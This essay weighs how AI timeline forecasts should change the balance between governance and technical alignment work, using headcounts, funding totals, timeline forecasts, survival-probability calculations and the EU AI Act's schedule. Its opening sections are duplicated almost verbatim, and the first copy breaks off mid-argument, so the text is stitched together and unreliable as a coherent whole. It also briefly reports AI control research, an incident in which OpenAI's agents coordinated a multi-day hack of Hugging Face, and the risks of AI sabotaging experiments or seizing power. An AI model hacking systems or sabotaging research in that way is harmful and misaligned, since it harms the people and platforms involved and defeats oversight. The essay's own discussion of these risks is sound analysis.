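# How beliefs about AI timelines should change the balance between governance and technical alignment work

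## The choice between governance and technical work

People who want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to go well mostly do either technical alignment work or governance work. Technical alignment work is research and engineering that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check that they do. Governance work deals with the laws, agencies, standards, company commitments, norms and treaties that shape how companies and states build and use AI. Both rely on the same few donors and some of the same people, so expanding one usually leaves less money and fewer people for the other.

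How to divide effort between governance and technical work depends partly on when transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation, arrives, because much of the work is useful only if it produces results before then. Nobody knows the date, so forecasters use a timeline distribution, which gives a probability for each possible arrival date. People with "short timelines" put most of the probability on the next few years.

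### Fast and slow work on both sides

Much technical alignment work uses existing models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF started as safety research and is now ordinary practice. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field built from 323 dated events, found 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. In AI control, researchers assume that a model may be working against its users and design safeguards to stop it from doing damage. They can test a safeguard on a current model and learn fairly soon whether it works.

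Foundational theory can take more than a decade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, turned in 2013 to "agent foundations", the attempt to understand an idealised agent mathematically before anyone builds one. *A genealogy of AI safety* points out that MIRI had not solved the problem eleven years later, when it left technical research for communications and policy.

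Governance work varies just as widely in how long it takes. A treaty can take years of negotiation, and a new agency needs legal powers, a budget and staff. The US president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and it can bind federal agencies the same day. A company can rewrite its own rules for releasing a model about as quickly. All of these depend on a good deal of earlier research and persuasion. The largest funder in the field, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), invited applications in technical AI governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026.

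When someone argues that there is no time left for governance or alignment research, it is worth asking which kind of work they mean.

### Portfolios and the margin

In this debate, a portfolio is how a community or funder divides its people and money between kinds of work. The practical question is where the next million dollars or the next ten hires should go, given what everyone is already doing. Career choice is a separate matter. A gifted mathematician who dislikes policy work should probably do technical work even if the field as a whole needs more people in governance.

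A portfolio can also include bets that no single forecast would justify together. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grantmaking describes one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years and other teams that hedge across different arrival dates.

Four ideas from economics do most of the work in arguments about the split.

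The maturation lag is the time between starting a piece of work and its first real effect on how people build or use AI. Extra spending cannot eliminate this lag. Coefficient Giving argues that grants also take time to have an effect, because organisations need to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years.

Depreciation is the rate at which finished work loses its value. Governance work can lose its value when a new administration reverses it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A safety method can also lose its value when developers change how they build models.

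Diminishing returns set in when each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The first lifeguard on a beach, for example, saves more lives than the tenth. Diminishing returns are the usual reason to fund both governance and technical work, even for someone who is sure which matters more.

Governance and technical alignment work can be complements, meaning each is of little use alone, or substitutes, meaning one can replace the other. They are complements when companies have no reason to install a safeguard unless a rule requires it, since such a rule works only if someone has invented the safeguard. They are partly substitutes in the case of a treaty that halted the most advanced development, which would make some alignment research less urgent. The more the two are complements, the worse it is to put all the effort into one.

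### Two opposing rules of thumb

According to one rule of thumb, short timelines favour technical fixes because there isn't time to build institutions. If transformative AI is three years away and a law would take five years to pass and enforce, the law would come too late, but a safeguard that engineers can install next month could still help.

The argument that short timelines favor technical work depends on four assumptions. The first is that all governance is slow, including executive orders and company rules. The second is that the alignment problem is small enough, or divisible enough, for a few years of engineering to make a real difference. The third is that developers will adopt the fixes without being forced to. The fourth is that policy can't change when advanced AI arrives, since a measure that delayed it would also give slower work more time.

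The opposite rule is that short timelines favour governance, because nobody can solve alignment in time. The forum user sammyboiz defends the same priority in *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, addressed to effective altruists (EAs), who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. The post considers how the movement should divide its effort, setting aside that many readers are better suited to technical work. It argues that much alignment research also makes AI more capable and so shortens timelines, that outsiders cannot access the most advanced models, and that a company may ignore a safeguard because it takes time and effort. The post recommends campaigning for a pause, a slowdown or a treaty.

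The second and third of those objections would hold just as well if transformative AI were forty years away. The argument from time appears more bluntly in a reply to the post: there is "no realistic prospect" of solving alignment before the companies build human-level AI or something beyond it. This argument depends on the assumption that more money and people cannot speed alignment up enough. The recommendation also works only if governments can act within the same short window and someone makes good use of any delay they win. If neither alignment nor policy can be ready in two years, shifting effort from alignment to policy will not help.

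Another participant in the same discussion disputed the premise, arguing that alignment looked much easier than people had expected in 2015 because the language models of the day followed instructions and did not resist being shut down. GPT-4 was the natural example at the time, and the evidence has changed since. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was citing an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

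The exchange went one step further, and this step seems to me the most useful part of it.

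## The choice between governance and technical work

People who want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to go well mostly work on either technical alignment or governance. Technical alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check that they do. Governance work deals with the laws, agencies, standards, company commitments, norms and treaties that shape how companies and states build and use AI. Both rely on the same few donors and partly on the same people, so more money or staff for one usually means less for the other.

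How to split effort between governance and technical work depends partly on when transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change civilisation) arrives, because much of the work must produce results before then to matter. Because the date is uncertain, forecasters use a timeline distribution, which gives a probability for each possible arrival date. "Short timelines" refers to a distribution that puts most of the probability on the next few years.

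### Fast and slow work on both sides

A lot of technical alignment work uses models that already exist. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF started as safety research and is now ordinary practice. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field built from 323 dated events, found 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. In AI control, researchers assume that a model may be working against its users and design safeguards to stop it doing damage anyway. They can test a safeguard on a current model and learn fairly soon whether it works.

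Foundational theory progresses more slowly. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, turned to "agent foundations", the attempt to understand an idealised agent mathematically before anyone builds one. Eleven years later, it changed its mission from technical research to communications and policy without having solved the problem, as *A genealogy of AI safety* points out.

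Governance work also varies in how long it takes. A treaty can take years of negotiation, and a new agency needs legal powers, a budget and staff. The US president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and it can bind federal agencies the same day. A company can rewrite its own rules for releasing a model about as quickly. All of these take a good deal of research and persuasion beforehand. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited applications in technical AI governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis.

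When someone argues that there is no time left for governance or alignment research, it is worth asking which kind of governance or research they mean.

### Portfolios and the margin

In this debate, a portfolio is how a community or funder divides its people and money between kinds of work. The practical question is where the next million dollars or ten hires should go, given what everyone is already doing. Career choice is a separate question because it also depends on personal fit. A gifted mathematician who dislikes committee work, for example, should probably do mathematics even if the field needs more lobbyists.

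A portfolio can also combine bets based on different forecasts. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years and others that hedge across different arrival dates.

A few ideas from economics do most of the work in arguments about the split.

The maturation lag is the time between starting a piece of work and its first real effect on how people build or use AI. Extra money cannot eliminate this lag, and the money itself takes time to use. Coefficient Giving reasons that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years.

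Depreciation is the rate at which finished work loses its value. Governance work can lose value when a new administration reverses a policy, as when President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. A safety method can also lose value when developers change how they build models.

The usual reason to fund both governance and technical work, even for someone who is sure which matters more, is that both have diminishing returns. Each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, just as the first lifeguard on a beach saves more lives than the tenth.

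Governance and technical alignment work can be complements, meaning that each is of little use alone, or substitutes, meaning that one can replace the other. If companies have no reason to install a safeguard, a rule has to require it, but that rule is useful only if someone has invented the safeguard. However, a treaty that halted the most advanced AI development would make some alignment research less urgent. The more the two are complements, the worse it is to put all resources into one.

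### Two opposing rules of thumb

According to one rule of thumb, short timelines favour technical fixes, because nobody can build institutions in time. If transformative AI is three years away and a law would take five years to pass and enforce, the law would come too late to help, but a safeguard that engineers can install next month would still have some value.

The argument that short timelines favor technical work over governance depends on four assumptions. The first is that all governance is slow, including executive orders and company rules. The second is that the alignment problem is small enough, or divisible enough, for a few years of engineering to make a real difference. The third is that developers will adopt the fixes voluntarily. The fourth is that policy can't change when advanced AI arrives, since a measure that delayed it would also allow more time for slower work.

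The opposite rule is that short timelines favour governance, because nobody can solve alignment in time. The forum user sammyboiz also puts governance first in *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a post for effective altruists (EAs), members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Sammyboiz sets aside the fact that many readers are better suited to technical work, so the post is about how effort should be divided overall. Its objections to alignment work are that much of the research also makes AI more capable and so shortens timelines, that outsiders lack access to the most advanced models, and that a company may ignore a safeguard because it takes time and effort. Sammyboiz recommends campaigning for a pause, a slowdown or a treaty.

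Poor access to models and indifferent companies would be problems even if transformative AI were forty years away. Someone replying to the post makes the argument from time more bluntly and sees "no realistic prospect" of solving alignment before the companies build human-level AI or something beyond it. That assumes more money and people cannot speed alignment up enough. The recommendation also depends on governments being able to act within the same short window, and on someone using any delay well (work meant mainly to create such a delay is called "buying time"). If neither alignment nor policy can be ready in two years, moving from one to the other would not help.

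Another participant in that discussion disputed the premise. They argued that alignment looked much easier than people had expected in 2015, because language models such as GPT-4 followed instructions and did not resist shutdown by default. The evidence has changed since then. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was citing an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

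Someone then pointed out that easy alignment would also favour governance, because alignment would need less help. The sceptic partly agreed, but said that the kind of governance worth having depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is hard, the priority is a way to delay AI until it is safe. If it is easy, the priority is stopping rogue actors from misusing AI and keeping AI from making a catastrophic war more likely. This seems right, and it means we can learn little from the size of a governance budget without knowing what it funds.

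Both rules are also flawed because they compare quick projects on the side they favour with slow projects on the other. An executive order takes less time than a decade of agent foundations research, and a new safeguard takes less time than a treaty, but neither comparison shows whether the next dollar should go to governance or technical work.

### How many people work on each side

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025), the fullest recent headcount, estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these estimates, the ratio of technical to non-technical staff fell from 3 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1 in three years, because technical staff doubled while non-technical staff grew fivefold.

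McAleese found organisations with an AI search tool, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. For the non-technical groups, this meant guessing what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. The lists are imperfect. For example, Apart Research appears twice in the technical one, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

Readers raised bigger problems with McAleese's count. It included 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that maybe a quarter of the centre's work concerned transformative AI. A technical safety academic objected that the method counts employees of AI safety organisations, and so misses the many university researchers who do the same work under another name. Those two corrections would shift the balance back towards technical work. But another commenter said the count also leaves out a large social-science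 literature on AI policy, so the net error could go either way.

The staff estimates for companies are also weak. McAleese listed 90 technical safety staff across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and no governance staff for Anthropic. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson meant that this number was alarmingly small, but a full airliner would hold well over 90 people.

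For the timing question, what people work on matters as much as how many there are. The entries in McAleese's lists add up to 489 non-technical staff, of whom only 79 are at groups classed as advocacy and 85 are at the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Of the 620 technical staff, 12 are at active groups working on agent foundations or theoretical research, so almost all the technical staff counted do something other than the slow theory described above.

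### How much money goes to each side

Total AI safety funding is easier to find than its split between governance and technical work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders whose figures add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Funding is growing so fast that the 2025 headcount is probably well out of date.

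Many of the entries are best guesses. Some money appears twice because one funder gives it to another, which regrants it. The expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation is based on grants it had not yet listed publicly, and its programme also covers biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people. The $100 million for the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic is the upper limit of all its giving, which includes animal welfare.

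None of this separates governance from technical work. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together, but gives no matching figure for governance. Subtracting the 2025 figure from the total for its main AI fund doesn't give the governance share, because the public database shows only $324 million for the whole fund that year. Manifund explains that the database leaves out some large grants.

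*A genealogy of AI safety* reports $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023, the most recent year with an actual split. The governance figure was $0.4 million in 2018. A single year is weak evidence, though, because one grant can make up most of the total. In 2017, for example, $30 million of the $43.2 million that Open Philanthropy put into technical safety went to OpenAI. Fieldbuilding, such as fellowships and regranting funds, is counted separately from both and was the largest category over the whole period, at $326 million of about $764 million in itemised grants.

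The largest grants are the best evidence of the balance between governance and technical work in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's appear to favour technical work. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control. Some smaller funders favour governance. According to Manifund, governance is the only named AI programme at Macroscopic, and the Astralis Foundation, which plans to move about $100 million this year, concentrates on international cooperation and on safety and governance capacity in Asia and Europe. A reasonable guess is that technical work gets a larger share of philanthropic money than of staff, but nobody has shown this.

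A grant database called Trace may eventually settle the matter. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants, and users can break the funding down by cause. For now, Manifund, which built Trace, cautions that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. Better labels would not fully separate governance funding from technical funding, because single grants often pay for both. FAR.AI, a technical lab, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that the money would double its research team and launch a technical governance division.

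Grant totals also exclude what companies spend on their own safety teams, as well as campaign money, which matters a good deal for governance. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group opposed to AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported that the group received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups campaigning for AI safety had become a major funding force in the midterm elections.

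## Timeline forecasts and the chance that work finishes in time

In late 2026, well-informed forecasters gave arrival dates for advanced AI that were more than ten years apart, partly because they were predicting different things.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The detailed forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. This is, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that a stronger system, able to beat top human experts at virtually every task and automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

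Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a recent estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

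The forecasters then projected the trend forward in several simple ways, which gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their main model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. That date deserves little weight, because the model had just failed badly and they could not work out why. The simpler projections are more persuasive, but several of them use figures that Anthropic's staff reported about themselves.

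Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts those figures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI let them work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked about going back from the newest models to GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli's stronger objection is that a company whose researchers become more productive will probably give them more computing power for experiments, which could explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as the help from AI does.

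In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that by AGI Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He made the forecast in an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the dates as 2028 or 2029.

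On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,800 people have predicted when someone will announce the first "general AI system". In October 2025, the median forecast on the question page (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033. It was September 2032 in March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the question, and November 2030 in July 2026. The forecast moved more than two and a half years earlier in about nine months. The July figure predates METR's estimate.

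The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), gives a much later median of 2038 for transformative AI. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance on either side. He had not changed the median by July, according to the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). In it, he argued that coding may not be what limits AI research, that growth in computing power may slow, and that recent leaps came mostly in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In his view, nobody knows how many more abilities AI will have to master after it has beaten the current tests.

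Past forecasts are a reason to distrust later dates for what AI will be able to do. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with the results. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a forecasting panel, and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though nobody had yet formally validated the result. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting, predicted even slower progress. Todd found that the leaders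 of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's findings are therefore a better reason to bring forward forecasts of AI's abilities than forecasts of its effects on the world.

Several of the forecasts that Ord quotes are now out of date. One is Daniel Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Within weeks, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote both *AI 2027* and the November update, had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the November forecast is shorter still. Ord also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well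 as a human, but Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and only 2027 is left.

### What has to happen by the deadline

Automated AI research, AGI and transformative AI are different deadlines. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company while most of the economy carried on as before. The Metaculus question and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* both require a single system to pass the same set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell whether they are talking to a machine. Ord's threshold is AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

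The gap between the deadlines depends on how quickly automated AI research would lead to everything else. Mowshowitz thinks this would happen quickly, because a company would use its automated researchers to build better AI. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They expect progress to stall because AI needs data from outside AI research, such as how to do other jobs. METR's estimate covers only AI research, so it cannot settle that argument.

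Ord makes a related argument by comparing a superintelligent system to a brilliant new graduate, who still lacks the experience to run Apple. Ord thinks the system might need between six months and 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job. This is a good reason to expect economic change to lag behind intelligence. It is less reassuring about a takeover, because an AI might be able to seize power without the experience that senior jobs require.

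The deadline also depends on the type of work. A safeguard against AI systems sabotaging a company's experiments has to be ready when the company starts relying on those systems for research. A programme for people who lose their jobs to AI needs to be ready by the time the job losses begin. For many laws and treaties, the deadline is what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before the public notices anything unusual.

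Some forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues made that assumption in November, and the AI Futures Project described its August forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Anyone who thinks a slowdown is possible should plan for somewhat later dates. Mowshowitz makes the same point about action by companies or governments.

### Why the median is not enough

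In Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which Kokotajlo has since replaced, the most likely single year for transformative AI to arrive was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord calculated that this forecast implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

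Most people who hear "four years" will think of three to five years. Ord says that a policymaker who understood the whole forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when AI would arrive. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

When two forecasts have the same median, the less certain one can also give a slow project a better chance of finishing in time and a fast project a worse one. Suppose two people both have a median of five years, but one is confident and the other is very unsure. The confident forecaster might give a ten-year project a 1% chance of finishing in time, while the unsure one gives it 24%. For a two-year project, the confident forecaster might see almost no risk of being late, while the unsure one sees an 18% risk.

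There are good reasons to be unsure about AI timelines. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Although the thresholds varied a little, this careful forecaster's median moved by about four decades in under five years. Ord mainly argues that nobody should be confident that their own camp is right, because informed people continue to disagree.

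### The discount for being too late

The simplest way to use a timeline distribution is to ask how likely a project is to finish first. Let T be the number of years until transformative AI arrives, and L the project's maturation lag in years. The survival probability S(L) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived after L years:

S(L) = Pr(T > L)

A project worth V if it finishes in time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of V × S(L), where S(L) is the probability that it finishes in time.

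Ord applies this to writing a book. It takes about five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, publish it and give it time to influence readers. Ord thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so S(5) is 0.8 and the book keeps 80% of its value. Ord once assumed there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, but came to see this as a mistake. A 20% loss is small compared with the usual difference in value between a person's best project and their second best.

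The lag is usually uncertain too. In that case, the right method is to work out S for each possible lag and average the results, weighted by how likely each lag is:

Share of value kept = p₁ × S(L₁) + p₂ × S(L₂) + …

When a project's lag is uncertain, the share of its value it can be expected to keep is the average of S over the possible lags, not S at the average lag. Suppose a bill is equally likely to take effect after one year or after five, and S(1) is 0.81, S(3) is 0.31 and S(5) is 0.13. The bill's expected share is the average of 0.81 and 0.13, or 47%. Using its average lag of three years would give only 31%. When time is short, a project with some chance of finishing early is worth more than an estimate based on its average lag.

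The formula assumes that the lag and the arrival date are independent, which may be false. For example, a frightening advance in AI could bring the arrival date closer and also persuade a legislature to hurry. The formula also gives full credit to a law that takes effect a week before transformative AI, even though the law may achieve very little by then, and no credit to a treaty that is a week late. L should include only the time that remains, so it is two years for a project that is three years into a five-year plan.

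### Three reference distributions

Three illustrative timeline distributions let readers compare projects without choosing a single forecaster. Their medians, counted from December 2026, are 2 years for the short case, 5 for the middle and 12 for the broad.

All three distributions are lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution has an early peak and a long tail of late dates. Ord found this general shape in forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, although their medians were very different. The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm, so with a spread of 0.8, about two-thirds of the probability lies between the median divided by 2.2 and the median multiplied by 2.2.

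For a median m and a spread s, the survival probability is

S(L) = 1 − Φ(ln(L / m) / s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Distribution | Median (years) | Spread | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) | S(5) | S(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 5 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Broad | 12 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

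The choice of distribution hardly matters for work that takes a few months, but work that takes five years keeps 79% of its value under the broad distribution and 13% under the short one.

The AI Futures Project forecasts earlier arrival than even the short case. The short case gives a 19% chance of arrival within a year, whereas Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is close to the short case, and the Metaculus median from July falls between the short and middle cases. These last two forecasts are for AGI, so someone who expects a long gap between AGI and transformative AI should use a later distribution.

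The broad case closely matches the early part of Ord's forecast. It gives a 10% chance of arrival within about three years, a 21% chance within five and a median of 2038. Its tail is shorter than Ord's, with an 80% interval that ends at about 49 years rather than 100. This difference doesn't affect the projects in the table, because a ten-year project finishes in time whether AI arrives in 49 years or in 100.

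Readers can also use the table to adjust a forecast that assumes no slowdown. Suppose the short case assumes full-speed development, and there is a one in five chance of a slowdown that delays every arrival date by three years. With the slowdown, a five-year project has the same chance of finishing in time as a two-year project has without one, which is 50%. The five-year project's overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.50, or about 20% instead of 13%.

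### Whether specialists underrate slow work

Ord claims that people who work on transformative AI are probably underrating projects that need five or more years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students, doing foundational research and rising through a government department. Ord remembers Allan Dafoe trying to found a field called "AI governance" about ten years ago, when Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice. This example shows that slow work can have large benefits, but it doesn't show how likely a similar project started now is to have ten years before transformative AI arrives.

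Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years, it would remain their best about half the time after they allowed for AI timelines. One test of this guess is how much better a five-year project must be than a one-year project to have the same expected value. The ratio is S(1)/S(5), which is about 1.25 in the broad case and 1.9 in the middle case. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so plenty of five-year projects would meet both thresholds.

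In the short case, the five-year project loses 87% of its value and has to be more than six times as good, which some projects would be. Ord said in the July interview that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that having 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for this. Ten times the impact would be enough even with the 87% loss.

If the deadline is AI that beats top experts, the middle of the 35–65% range in the AI Futures Project's forecast implies a median of roughly one year. With the same spread as the short case, a five-year project would keep only about 2% of its value. It would have to be more than 20 times as good as a one-year project to be the better choice, and very few people have an option like that.

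Ord's claim therefore holds under the newer forecasts only for people who still give real weight to later dates. Someone who finds the three reference cases equally plausible should average their survival probabilities, which gives a five-year project 47% of its value. That is well below the 80% in Ord's book example, but still enough to justify a project several times better than the alternatives. Ord's further claim, that specialists have gone too far towards short-term work, is harder to check. Ord admits not knowing the full portfolio, and the people who shortened their timelines in November had reasons that Ord could not have considered in March.

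Ord thinks it would be a mistake for everyone to make the same bet, but doesn't want everyone to hedge in the same way either. In Ord's view, people who can achieve something now should continue, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up merely because AI might arrive first.

With equal weight on the three cases, about two-thirds of the value of a ten-year project comes from the broad case, so such a project should suit a world in which AI arrives late. Ord suggests that by 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, China may have a large chip industry, and the public may be much more willing to regulate AI. A ten-year plan that works only with today's companies and politicians could therefore be useless even if it finishes in time.

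## How long laws, agencies and company commitments take

To apply the survival calculation to a law, someone has to choose a start date and an end date. A government proposes the law, a legislature adopts it, it enters into force, its rules begin to apply, and eventually a regulator enforces it. Years can separate these stages. Companies often prepare before the rules apply, so the law's first effect usually comes between adoption and the first enforcement.

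### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that the national governments agreed their position in December 2022, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024. The Act entered into force that August. Adoption took 37 months, which is slow for the EU. Laws that the institutions settled at first reading, as they did the AI Act, took about 18 months on average in the European Parliament's 2014–2019 term.

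Entry into force changed little by itself, because the rules apply in stages. Bans on certain uses of AI began in February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, began in August 2025. The Commission could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, 64 months after the proposal, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

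The rules on general-purpose models took less than the full 64 months. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that Parliament and the Council added that chapter during the negotiations. Negotiators settled it in December 2023, and companies had to comply 20 months later. Adding a new rule to a bill already under negotiation can save years.

The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, take effect much later. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard.

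The EU responded by postponing the rules. The Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. These dates are 79 and 87 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time" and called the changes mostly cosmetic.

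The short reference distribution gives a 19% chance that transformative AI arrives before the stand-alone rules apply, and about a 41% chance that it arrives before the product rules do. The rules on general-purpose models, which are already in force, matter more for catastrophic risk.

The Omnibus also shows that the EU can legislate quickly, as it took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about a year at most after it was added. It was narrow and had few opponents, and the Omnibus had a deadline that nobody wanted to miss.

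National governments have been slower than the EU institutions. Member states had to name a single contact point for enforcement by August 2025, but only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). National governments will handle much of the enforcement against high-risk systems.

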